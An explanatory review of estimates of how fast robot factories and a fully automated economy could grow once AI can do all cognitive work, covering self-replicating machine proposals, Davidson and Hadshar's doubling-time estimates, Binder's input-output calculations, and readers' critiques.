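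Simple reactions are enough to route machines around a broken track, but probably not to keep a workshop running. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* later proposed a 50-kilogram machine shop that copies itself, and comments on the proposal identify AI as the missing part. A robot would have to do a machinist's everyday chores, such as replacing worn cutting tools and clearing tangled metal shavings. Lackner pointed out that robots could already build a car in 16 hours with almost no human labour. But car factories still bought parts and machines from other companies and had people to deal with jams and breakdowns.

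### What followed

Little came of the design. In 1995 Lackner and Wendt hoped to start designing prototypes and testing the soil chemistry within a few months, and they estimated that developing the system would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion. Kolbert writes that Lackner later set the self-copying machines aside and worked on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Symmetry's *Physicist turned carbon-catcher* reports that he regarded the idea mostly as an "exciting thought experiment".

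Other people's work has covered only parts of what a colony would need. Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* quotes a report from a 2003–2004 research programme, which found that no large-scale effort had taken self-copying machines even to the demonstration stage. Metzger and colleagues describe field tests in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010 of equipment for processing lunar soil. By then NASA had tested using carbon to extract oxygen from soil, a process related to the auxon chemistry, but had not field-tested systems for the other steps.

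The RepRap 3D printer can print copies of its own plastic parts, but not yet its motors and control electronics. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats printing these as the remaining steps towards a machine that could build any other. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) notes that the idea of machines copying themselves from raw materials is more than half a century old. It argues that metal 3D printing and new ways of processing materials have made self-copying more realistic than ever, provided that someone supplies the "vitamin" parts, which the machine can't make itself.

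## Robot factories after AI can do all cognitive work

Lackner and Wendt's design lacked an AI that could keep a workshop running. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) assume that AI can do any cognitive work as well as the best people. They estimate that, starting from today's technology, robots and factories could then double about once a year at first, and eventually every few days or weeks.

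Davidson and Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, describe the piece as a rough research note. Readers of the online version found several weak points, and Davidson and Hadshar conceded some of them.

### From directed workers to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to transform office work before physical work. AI can learn office tasks from documents and recordings, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Developers can also run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as they have trained it, but even with a perfect humanoid robot design, manufacturers would need years to reach production in the millions.

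They therefore expect AI to start by directing human workers, which doesn't require better robots. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them as they work. AI could also use the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects.

People can only work so efficiently, so demand would then shift to robots that replace them. Many of the early robots might be humanoids, because most existing equipment suits human bodies. As with the auxons, a network of factories would do the copying together, so no single robot would need to copy itself.

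Eventually, large machines would reach a limit on how fast they can build things. Davidson and Hadshar expect smaller machines to be faster, partly because a small object has more surface for its weight and can take in material more quickly. They call the end point nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that can build a wide range of structures.

Several readers asked why a superintelligent AI would use robots when it could go straight to nanotechnology. One author replied that they assume AI only as capable as top human experts, and accepted that industry might skip the robot stage.

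### Ten times the output with human workers

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Three factors produce the estimate:

| Factor | Increase | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2× | Within a firm, the best workers in mostly manual jobs produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3× | Firms well above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
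| More manual workers | about 2× | The authors' judgement that many office workers would switch |

The factors multiply to twelve, rounded to ten. "Best" means three standard deviations above the mean for workers and two for firms. The threshold is lower for firms because the top firms also have better equipment, which AI can't supply quickly. Still, productive firms probably employ better workers too, so multiplying the first two factors may count some of that advantage twice.

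The third factor is the weakest. One reader pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide and doubted that many office workers would choose manual work over unemployment benefits.

Extra labour also needs machines and materials to work with. The same reader noted that metal and chemical plants already run day and night. Economists commonly assume that, with the same machinery, output rises with roughly the 0.6 power of labour. Doubling both the number of workers and their productivity would then multiply output by 2.3 instead of four. With the threefold gain from better organisation, output would rise about sevenfold.

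Tenfold may also be too low. The researcher David Manheim objected that the estimate assumes worker productivity is normally distributed, when the best workers may be many times better than average. Most of the evidence also comes from wages and firms in the United States, and poor countries could gain more.

### How long the first robot doubling would take

The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if AI ran the factories and robots did all the work.

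Their preferred method compares the value of a factory's output with the value of its buildings and equipment. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all of that value went into new factories and machines, replacing the original stock would take 5.4 / 2.6, or about 2.1 years.

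New factories could start contributing before the two years were up, so growth would compound at 2.6 / 5.4, or 0.48 per year. If new equipment worked immediately, the doubling time would be 1.4 years. But factories usually take one to two years to build, which means a lag of roughly six months to a year. With that lag, the doubling time rises to between 1.75 and 2 years, close to the simple two-year estimate.

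Davidson and Hadshar then assume that better management by AI would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, from about two years to between six months and a year. They base this factor on the twofold gain for workers and threefold gain for firms, but lower it because building factories quickly is hard. The one-year estimate therefore depends on evidence about human workers and the firms that employ them.

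The method also treats wages as available for investment, although robots would cost money too. Davidson and Hadshar think running factories at night would more than make up for this cost. That is plausible for light manufacturing, which one reader estimated runs about 100 hours a week, but not for steelworks, which already run day and night.

Their other method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own cost:

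1. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot works three times as many hours and, with good AI direction, does twice as much per hour. Its work is worth $240,000 a year.
3. The robot costs about $100,000, so it pays for itself in five months.

This is too fast, because the $100,000 covers only the robot's share of a factory that lasts about ten years. To double the number of robots in one year, the industry would have to pay for the new factory space within that year, at ten times the usual annual cost. Payback would take about 13 months if factory space makes up a fifth of the robot's price, and about two years if it makes up the whole price.

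Davidson and Hadshar estimate one to two years after allowing for the cost of building quickly. They then halve this, assuming that human cognitive work makes up half the cost of a robot and that AI would do it for almost nothing, which again gives a year or less. They put less weight on this method, and the price of today's humanoids is indeed an uncertain starting point, since it ranges from $30,000 to $150,000.

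According to Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder's calculation from US industry accounts also gives roughly annual doubling. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Binder was one of two people who suggested the capital comparison to Davidson and Hadshar. Their own estimates of the first doubling also vary, from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

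Both methods assume that the industry reinvests everything. In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a co-author acknowledged that growth would be five times slower if people kept consuming 80 per cent of output. A one-year doubling time would then become five years, which is hardly faster than the recent growth in robots.

### Land and raw materials

One reader objected that cheap robot labour would make everything else scarce, with demand pushing up the prices of land, ore and energy. The reader added that new mines take much longer to open than factories, citing more than a decade for exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and start-up.

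One author replied that the estimate already includes resource costs, because some of the new capital could go into mining. That would be true of a calculation for the whole economy, but these figures cover only manufacturing. Manufacturers buy ore and electricity from other industries, and the $5.4 trillion doesn't include those industries' mines and power stations.

The reply about construction time is better. A mine that takes three years to build doesn't limit robots to doubling every three years, because the industry can start building eight times the mining capacity it needs today and have it ready after three annual doublings. This costs more, but mines are a small part of today's capital.

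Planning ahead becomes much harder if exploration takes ten years, since the industry would grow a thousandfold in that time. Davidson and Hadshar's argument therefore works only if robots and AI can find deposits much faster, or use materials that need little searching. Davidson and Hadshar say that shortages have so far led to substitution and better mining, and have never capped economic growth. Another reader replied that scarce land did hold back growth for most of human history. By that reader's upper estimate, the world economy has grown only about a hundred-thousandfold in ten thousand years, so its history is weak evidence about whether shortages would limit the next thousandfold increase.

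### Wright's law applied to robots

If robots became twice as easy to make, the same factories could make twice as many, and the doubling time would halve. Davidson and Hadshar use Wright's law to estimate how often the doubling time would halve. They have no reliable learning rate for robots, so they collect rates for other products, mostly from Nagy and colleagues (2013) and Bloom and colleagues (2020). The last column converts each rate into the fall in cost per doubling.

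| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |

The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy are for each doubling of research spending, not production. This is why the figure for chips is so high. Chip costs have never fallen by 97 per cent with each doubling of production. Applying these figures to robots assumes that research spending on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. ARK Invest, an investment firm, doesn't publish the data behind its estimate.

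Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one is shorter by the same proportion. If the doubling time halves after each doubling, it falls to a week in two years. If it halves after every three, reaching a week takes 17 doublings and 4.8 years. If it halves after every five, reaching a week takes 29 doublings and 7.6 years.

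These dates depend on faster construction as well as lower costs. If costs fell a thousandfold but the construction lag stayed at three months, the doubling time would fall from a year to 16 days. Without the lag, it would fall to nine hours.

### Whether intelligence can replace experience

Wright's law describes industries run by people, who learn partly by making things and seeing what goes wrong. One reader argued that superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot, so costs would fall faster with each doubling of cumulative production. One author thought it more likely that AI would get a single large gain and then improve at the usual rate. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, growth would reach a given doubling time with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion.

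This single gain would be fairly modest. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, ten times as much experience shortens it by a factor of 2.2. Shortening it by a factor of about 22 would take ten thousand times as much experience.

The reader replied that modern engineers can build a rope bridge that works on the first try, whereas ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures to learn how. The author accepted that AI might find similar shortcuts, perhaps even ten-thousandfold ones, and that it might keep improving after people had run out of ideas.

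The example supports the reader's argument only where the physics is already known. Engineers can calculate the strength of a rope, but they still run a new gearbox for months to learn how it wears. AI could design better tests and learn more from each one, and robots could run thousands of tests at once. AI couldn't observe five years of wear in a week, though it might find ways to predict it. Neither side offered data to settle how much of an industry's learning comes from this kind of experience.

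### How many doublings fit on Earth

Faster learning wouldn't help if the number of robots reached the Earth's limit first. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, rather than materials, to set that limit, because a capable machine can be made of common elements, as the human body is. If robots used 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and each needed 100 watts like a human body, there would be enough energy for 100 trillion of them, or about 12,000 per person.

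Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when the analysis was written, so production could grow a billionfold, or through about 30 doublings. If the doubling time starts at about a year and halves after every five doublings, it ends at about six days. If it halves after every three, it ends at about nine hours. If it halved after every doubling, it would end at less than a second, so that pattern clearly can't continue through all 30 doublings.

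Counting only humanoids greatly overstates the room for learning. The first million humanoids would come from an existing industry with plenty of steel and electricity, but 100 trillion would need vastly bigger mines, factories and power stations. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower learning in those industries could hold back the rest.

Energy supply is a better guide to how far the whole economy could expand. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth is about 10 petawatts, roughly 500 times the world's energy supply in 2025. Reaching that level would take nine doublings instead of 30. If the doubling time started at one year, it would fall to about six and a half weeks by halving after every three doublings, or to three and a half months by halving after every five. Doubling in days would require faster learning than in most of the industries in the table, or a jump to a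 different technology.

### Fruit flies, rats and duckweed

Davidson and Hadshar use examples from biology to show that such a technology is possible. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days. At 29 °C, an egg becomes an adult in a week and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become 202 in eight days. Rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, take about six weeks to double in good conditions.

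The estimate of days or weeks was originally presented as an upper bound on the speed of growth. A reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design, just as vehicles can go faster than cheetahs. A co-author agreed that "upper bound" was wrong. Machines might be faster than fruit flies, but they could also be slower, because fruit flies can't make all the machines in a modern economy or follow instructions from an AI.

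A more serious problem with comparing machines to animals is that animals eat ready-made materials. One reader estimated that industrial machinery takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to make and handles 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. At 10 watts per kilogram, a machine would need 116 days to handle as much energy as it took to build. Building animal tissue from food takes only about 1 megajoule per kilogram, or little more than a day at the same power, because the food already contains amino acids and other complex molecules. So flies may grow quickly mainly because of their diet, and machines that used plants and animals in the same way would eventually run out of them.

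Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, makes its own food from sunlight and doubles in 1.3 to 4.5 days, which shows that sunlight can power a doubling in days when the product is a leaf. But duckweed takes carbon from the air and dissolved minerals from water, and it doesn't have to build stems or break down rock, so its growth gives little indication of how quickly machines could make steel, glass and silicon.

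Another reader argued against even annual doubling, citing the energy payback time of solar panels, which the reader put at one to four years. The reader noted that the panels must also power the rest of the factory and charge its batteries. If panels with a one-year payback time used half their output for those purposes, they would take 1.4 years to double.

This objection is a good one for a solar economy built with today's panels. It is weak for later growth, because early robot factories could use other power sources and much lighter panels might have payback times of days. The reader agreed that payback times could fall a lot, up to the point where the panels became too fragile to survive a windstorm.

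Small machines also lose some of their advantage when many are packed together. A single cell sheds heat easily, but a heap of cells sheds heat only from its outer surface, much as one large machine would. Nanomachines would have to spread out in thin layers to keep their speed, and they would need a way to bring in materials and carry away products.

One reader suggested combining the speed of insects with the strength of large animals. AI would design fly-like organisms that multiplied and then merged into 100-kilogram biological robots. A gram of flies that doubled every two days would have enough mass for 10 billion robots after 100 days. One author asked whether there were any examples of metamorphosis doing this and called the idea a big jump, since larger and more sophisticated organisms tend to take longer to reproduce.

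### What faster growth would mean for rival countries

In a January 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discussed the case for weekly doubling times and the limits that natural resources might set. According to Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they also discussed why the case for self-reinforcing improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One possible reason, suggested in the 2025 note, is that robots that build robots would multiply exponentially even if their design never improved, so any improvement would make the growth accelerate.

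Davidson and MacAskill spent much of the conversation on military power, and considered whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its output every year while the others did not grow, it would match all of them combined in 19 months. They also discussed the idea that twice a rival's output could be worth 30 years of technological progress, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3 per cent a year takes about 30 years to double.

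An authoritarian country might lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial one by reinvesting more of its output. With the same technology, a country that put all its output into new factories would grow five times as fast as one that consumed 80 per cent of its output.

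## A fully automated economy calculated from US industry accounts

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* contains his full calculation from US industry accounts. It includes the mines and power stations that supply factories, which Davidson and Hadshar left out when they compared what factories produce with what the factories are worth. Binder assumes that robots and AI do all the work but that production otherwise works as it did in 2017. With plants running day and night, output could double in about ten months. Allowing for the cost of robots, poorer ore, building times and consumption raises the doubling time to a little over two years.

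### What industries buy from one another

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other. The entry for steel and cars, for example, gives the dollars of steel that go into each dollar's worth of cars. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis takes years to turn the answers into tables, so the latest detailed tables describe 2017. Binder uses 398 industries from them. He adds official figures for the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. He also includes public capital that industry depends on, such as $4.9 trillion of roads.

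The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy of 1950 still resembled that of 1945, whereas Binder applies the method to an economy in which machinery has sixteen times its present share of output.

If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, each industry's output has three uses:

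**output = intermediate inputs + replacement + new capital**

Some of the economy's output consists of intermediate inputs, goods that other industries use up, such as the steel in a car. Some replaces worn-out equipment. The rest is new capital, which determines how fast the economy grows.

### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy consists of a steelworks and a machine shop, with 200 identical machines that can work in either. A machine in the steelworks makes half a tonne of steel a year. A machine in the shop builds one new machine a year from half a tonne of steel. A tenth of the machines wear out every year.

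With 100 machines in each place, the steelworks makes 50 tonnes of steel a year and the shop turns it into 100 machines. Twenty of these replace worn-out machines and 80 add to the stock of 200, so the stock grows at 80/200, or 0.40 per year.

Moving 40 machines from the shop to the steelworks raises steel output to 70 tonnes, but the 60 machines left in the shop can use only 30. They build 60 machines, a net gain of 40, so growth falls to 0.20 per year. Moving 40 machines the other way also cuts growth to 0.20, because the shop's 140 machines then get only enough steel to build 60 new ones. Any split other than half and half leaves either steel or shop machines unused, so 0.40 is the highest rate the economy can sustain.

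The economy could grow faster for a while if it started with a stockpile of steel. With all 200 machines in the shop, it would grow at 0.90 per year until the steel ran out. Von Neumann therefore looked for the fastest *steady* growth, in which every industry grows at the same rate.

The same answer comes from writing the balance for each industry. If *s* is the tonnes of steel made per year, *m* the machines made per year and *g* the growth rate, then

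**s = 0.5m**

**m = (0.1 + g) × (2s + m)**

The last bracket is the stock of machines, because the steelworks needs two machines for each tonne it makes per year and the shop needs one for each machine it builds per year. Substituting the first line into the second gives 1 = 2 × (0.1 + *g*), so *g* is 0.4.

Binder solves 398 such balances together. In matrix form they are

**x = Ax + Dx + gBx**

Here *x* is the list of outputs. For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, *A* lists the goods the industry uses up, *D* the replacements it needs and *B* the capital it must already have. A computer finds the mix of outputs that gives the largest *g*, called the Von Neumann growth rate. In that mix, construction rises from 5 to 20 per cent of output and machinery from 1 to 17 per cent, while robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 per cent.

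### Results for 398 industries

The table gives the annual growth rate as Binder adds one cost after another. "Wartime hours" means that plants run day and night but stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.

| What the calculation includes | Present hours | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week | Doubling time at wartime hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
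| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| Lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

Longer hours help so much because each machine produces more while its wear stays the same. In the two-industry economy, doubling the hours would raise growth from 0.40 to 0.90 per year. Binder assumes that equipment wears out with age, regardless of use. If wear rose in proportion to use, the free-labour rate would fall by only about 0.025 at wartime hours and 0.09 with plants always running. He expects a robot economy to fall between these two assumptions about wear.

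Results for other rich countries are similar. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation at present hours for 18 of them, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, where the data are poor, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, compared with 0.54 in the United States. He found no reliable data for China, but expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour and less capital.

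Measuring goods in dollars instead of tonnes and kilowatt-hours can distort the growth rate when one entry averages very different goods, or when output is recorded in one place and the capital that produced it in another. Ireland's rate of 1.14 is an accounting artefact of the second kind, because multinational companies book profits there that they earn with factories elsewhere. High or low prices alone don't distort the rate. If steel cost twice as much, the figures for steel made and steel used would both double, and the growth rate would stay the same.

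Averaging is a problem in the American figures too. The tables of purchases cover 398 industries, but the figures for capital needs cover only about 70 groups, so each industry is given its group's average. An industry with unusually expensive plants, such as chipmaking, can therefore look much cheaper to expand than it is. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips make up too little of the capital to be the main bottleneck, but granted that a larger sector could have a bottleneck hidden within it.

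### Robots and computing

In Binder's calculation, robots lower the growth rate only slightly because he expects them to be cheap. He assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and, by working around the clock, replaces about four people working ordinary hours. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it does $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar started with $100,000 per robot and had to add the cost of factory space, which Binder counts separately as part of the capital each industry needs.

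For computing, the calculation uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that 10^15 operations per second is probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips, together with its share of a data centre, costs about $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. If each worker costs $70,000 a year, the server pays for itself in two to three weeks.

Both figures could be far too low. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, and nobody yet sells a $30,000 robot that can do a construction worker's job. In Binder's pessimistic case, robot bodies and computing are ten times as expensive, which cuts the growth rate at wartime hours from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and raises the doubling time from 11 to 18 months. Yet Binder writes in his shorter article that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly.

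In Binder's figures, the doubling time rises almost in proportion to these costs. Extending that pattern to costs a hundred times his central estimate gives a doubling time of about seven years, so his result depends on AI being cheap to run as well as capable. Binder accepts that an AI needing a thousand times more computing than a brain could slow growth greatly, but he doesn't expect that to last, because the cost of running a model of given ability falls quickly.

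### Ore and oil

A growing economy has to mine poorer ore and drill deeper wells. To test how much this matters, Binder multiplied the equipment that mining needs per unit of output and recalculated the growth rate, which was 0.79 per year before the change.

| What becomes costlier to extract | 2 times the equipment | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
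| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| All mining | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Metals matter little because mining them is a small part of the economy. Iron, which a growing industry needs most, is also plentiful. Even in an economy ten times today's size, mining each tonne would take only 1.4 times as much equipment as it does today.

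Copper is harder to supply because the ore gets poorer as more is mined. Ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. Halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of copper, so Binder assumes it takes twice the equipment. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, and doubling the economy's capital would take about as much again. The next ore to be mined would then contain 0.37 per cent copper. With ten times today's capital, it would contain 0.15 per cent, and each tonne of copper would take 3.3 times as much equipment as today.

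At concentrations below about 0.1 per cent, copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. A tenfold expansion takes only 3.3 doublings, so an economy growing a thousandfold would have to stop relying on copper early. Aluminium could replace it in most wiring, and aluminium motors are only about 1.3 times as large for the same output. Gold and silver may be harder to replace in electronics. One reader of the series calculated that extracting today's output of both metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

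Oil would run short first. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover about 1,500 billion more. By Binder's estimate, some 500 billion barrels went into building the capital that exists today. Growing fourfold means building three more copies of it, which would take everything that remains. That is the limit in his main text. An appendix adds the oil that vehicles and chemical plants would burn or use up meanwhile, and finds enough for little more than one doubling. (Binder wrote the appendices with heavy help from the AI model Claude and describes them as less polished than the main text.)

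Natural gas would last until the economy was 8 to 10 times its current size, and coal would last far longer, though burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate. Another reader pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas. Binder agreed that substitutes exist and said the oil limit applies only to today's methods.

### Running the economy on solar power

An economy without fossil fuels would need about 1.4 times as much electricity as now, and much more capital to generate it. With costs projected for 2030 and plants running wartime hours, the economy in Binder's model grows at 0.68 per year on solar panels alone. Adding batteries that store four hours of output lowers the rate to 0.45, which means doubling every 18 months. With nuclear power, the rate is 0.50. At 2023 costs, solar with batteries gives 0.37.

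A reader pointed out that four hours of battery storage can't power a factory through the night, let alone a cloudy week, and Binder agreed. Adding more batteries would lower the growth rate further. Factories that stopped after sunset would need fewer batteries, but they would lose the long operating hours that raised the growth rate.

This weakens the figure of 0.70 in the main results. Binder gets it by doubling the capital that mining needs, and he intends the doubling to cover both poorer ore and the switch to renewable power. But 0.70 is slightly above what his model gives for solar panels with no batteries. It therefore applies to an economy that still burns fossil fuels or gets its storage almost free, as do the later figures of 0.59 and 0.32, which start from it.

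### Construction time

Lags are a smaller obstacle to fast growth. The main results assume an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which corresponds to buildings that take a year to finish. If buildings took four years to finish, making the average wait two years, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 per year before any other adjustment. At that rate, which is slow for these models, the economy would still double in 17 months.

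Construction makes up only about half of the capital in the fastest-growing economy, so slow building delays only part of it. But waiting for machinery reduces growth similarly. A six-month wait for equipment lowers growth to 0.64 even if buildings take no time to construct.

### Who would want the output

Consumption lowers the growth rate more than anything else in the table. Economists often model the choice between consuming now and investing for later with a rule named after Frank Ramsey:

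**growth rate = (maximum growth rate − discount rate) / θ**

The discount rate measures how much less people value the future than the present, including the risk that they won't live to see it. The number θ measures how much they prefer steady consumption to a small amount now and a large amount later. A discount rate of 0.1 per year and a θ of 1.5 reproduce Binder's results to within rounding. At these values, people reinvest a little over half of output, and growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 per year.

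Published estimates of θ mostly lie between 1 and 2, which would give a doubling time of 17 to 34 months. The true range is surely wider, because nobody has measured how people choose when capital doubles every year.

If the economy also ran on solar power with four-hour batteries, growth would be slower still. The calculation would start from 0.45 instead of 0.70, and the same lags and consumption would reduce that to roughly 0.2 per year, or a doubling about every three and a half years. The world's solar generation already grows slightly faster than that, but in this economy the steelworks, mines and factories would all be growing too.

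Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment up. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the output after two years. A reader of the series asked who would buy all the output, since companies today make things because somebody eventually wants them. Others answered that factories can keep building factories whether or not anyone wants a car, and that an arms race can absorb any amount of output. The reader replied that an arms race is a special case, not the normal continuation of today's economy.

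That reader has a point, because input-output tables record what production requires, not what people would choose to do with machines that copy themselves. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder in September 2026, made a similar criticism, writing that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

Binder's claim is conditional on full automation. Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, which he interprets as an unstated prediction that full automation won't happen. He allows that they may be right, but calls this a claim about technology, not economics. The economists Trammell and Korinek use growth theory to support the conditional claim. They find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. Their result supports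 the direction of Binder's estimate, but not the figure of one year.

### Getting there from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but the American economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool plants. Binder models the shift to the right mix as a planning problem, merging the 398 industries into 71 to make it solvable. The planner starts with the existing factories, decides at each moment which to run and what to build, and must keep consumption of every good at or above today's level.

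Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because it is now tiny compared with what the growing economy needs. Electricity is the slowest of the essential industries to double, and the table gives its doubling times under different assumptions.

| Hours, average lag and reinvestment | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Present hours, no lag, full reinvestment | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
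| Wartime hours, no lag, full reinvestment | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Wartime hours, half a year, 50 per cent | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Wartime hours, one year, 30 per cent | 6.7 years | more than 3 years |

The first and third rows fit Binder's round figures of four years and then two. After two doublings the economy is close to its fastest-growing mix, and later doublings take about as long as in the steady-state calculation. At wartime hours, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth.

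Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output doesn't help in the early years, because the industries that make capital goods can't absorb it. Salvaging existing structures would also help little, since most buildings are in use and an empty house contains little that could be used to build a power station. Even if builders could recover nearly everything from the structures they demolished, electricity supply would double only a few months sooner.

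Starting with a small investment delays growth relatively little, as the doubling formula implies. In a simpler version of the model, investors build a separate robot economy beside the ordinary one. If they invest 13 per cent of national output in it every year, about what the United States now spends on all physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve. Investing 130 times less, a difference of about seven doublings, adds about seven years. One determined group of companies could therefore start the process on its own.

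These are the fastest paths available to a planner who never makes a mistake. Real investors would build too many of some factories and too few of others, and they would need time to become convinced that the robots work. The model also assumes that automated construction works well from the first day. But the economy may have shifted towards robots and data centres before full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition. Binder considers these effects at least as uncertain as the construction lags and doesn't try to estimate them.

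### Changing how things are made

All of these results assume the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when labour was expensive and capital cheap. With robots, labour would be cheap and capital expensive. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of today's wage. Capital would be expensive because a machine used in one factory couldn't help to build the next. He therefore looks for faster methods that already exist or once did.

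He starts from 0.68 per year, at wartime hours and with separate lags for each industry. These lags assume that automated builders match the fastest construction times on record and wait for no permits. He then makes four changes:

1. Remove what only people need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. This alone raises growth to 0.88 per year.
2. Run every plant more like the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more from its inputs than the average, but Binder counts only a third of the gap as something AI could close.
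3. Build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts thirty years is a waste in an economy that doubles every year, because almost all of its working life comes when it is a negligible part of the total.
4. Use more robot labour and less specialised machinery.

Together they raise growth to about 1.3 or 1.4 per year. The first change is the most certain, since a factory without people needs no canteen. The third is much less certain, because the limits on how far each kind of equipment could be simplified are Claude's engineering estimates, not measurements. Binder expects errors in individual items to have little effect on the total because most equipment can't change much. That would not hold if the estimates were all too optimistic.

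Old production methods provide a separate test of the fourth change. US input-output tables go back to 1947, and the free-labour growth rate calculated from them has more than halved since then. Over those decades, companies replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. If robot labour is nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery can be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and much more machinery.

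Binder found 97 industries whose products he could compare across at least some of the decades. For each industry, a computer chose the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017, but robots and computers always came from 2017. It mostly chose the oldest methods for heavy industry. Counting only goods he could compare in tonnes, kilowatt-hours or similar units, and removing offices and the like, he gets 1.12 per year. Including all 97 industries and most of the other changes gives 1.7 to 1.8, but many of those comparisons use inflation-adjusted dollars for products that have changed, such as machine tools between 1987 and 2017.

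His central estimate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. These doubling times are not comparable with the 26 months in the main results because they leave out consumption and the rising cost of ore and fuel. They also depend on fossil fuels. Without lags, the economy with its offices removed grows at 1.15 per year on today's energy mix but at only 0.48 if present-day solar plants supply the power. Solar generation then takes about 1.6 years of its own output to replace everything that went into building it, far longer than any other industry in the comparison. Cheaper factories and older steel mills barely help, so a solar economy could double in months only if its panels took much less time to generate the energy used to make them.

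## A solar power system designed to copy itself quickly

In the fourth part of his series, published in June 2026, Binder designs a solar power system that would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Its panels are plastic films that last a year, and its batteries are mostly iron ore. Counting the factories that make the parts, he calculates that the system could double in about 16 days.

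### Payback times of today's panels

Life-cycle studies add up the energy used in each step of making a panel. Sekkat, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment*, reviewed such studies and found that silicon panels take a median of 1.5 years to generate the energy used to make them. This figure assumes a site with 1,700 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre a year. Britain gets about 900 and parts of Chile about 3,000, so location alone can change the time about threefold.

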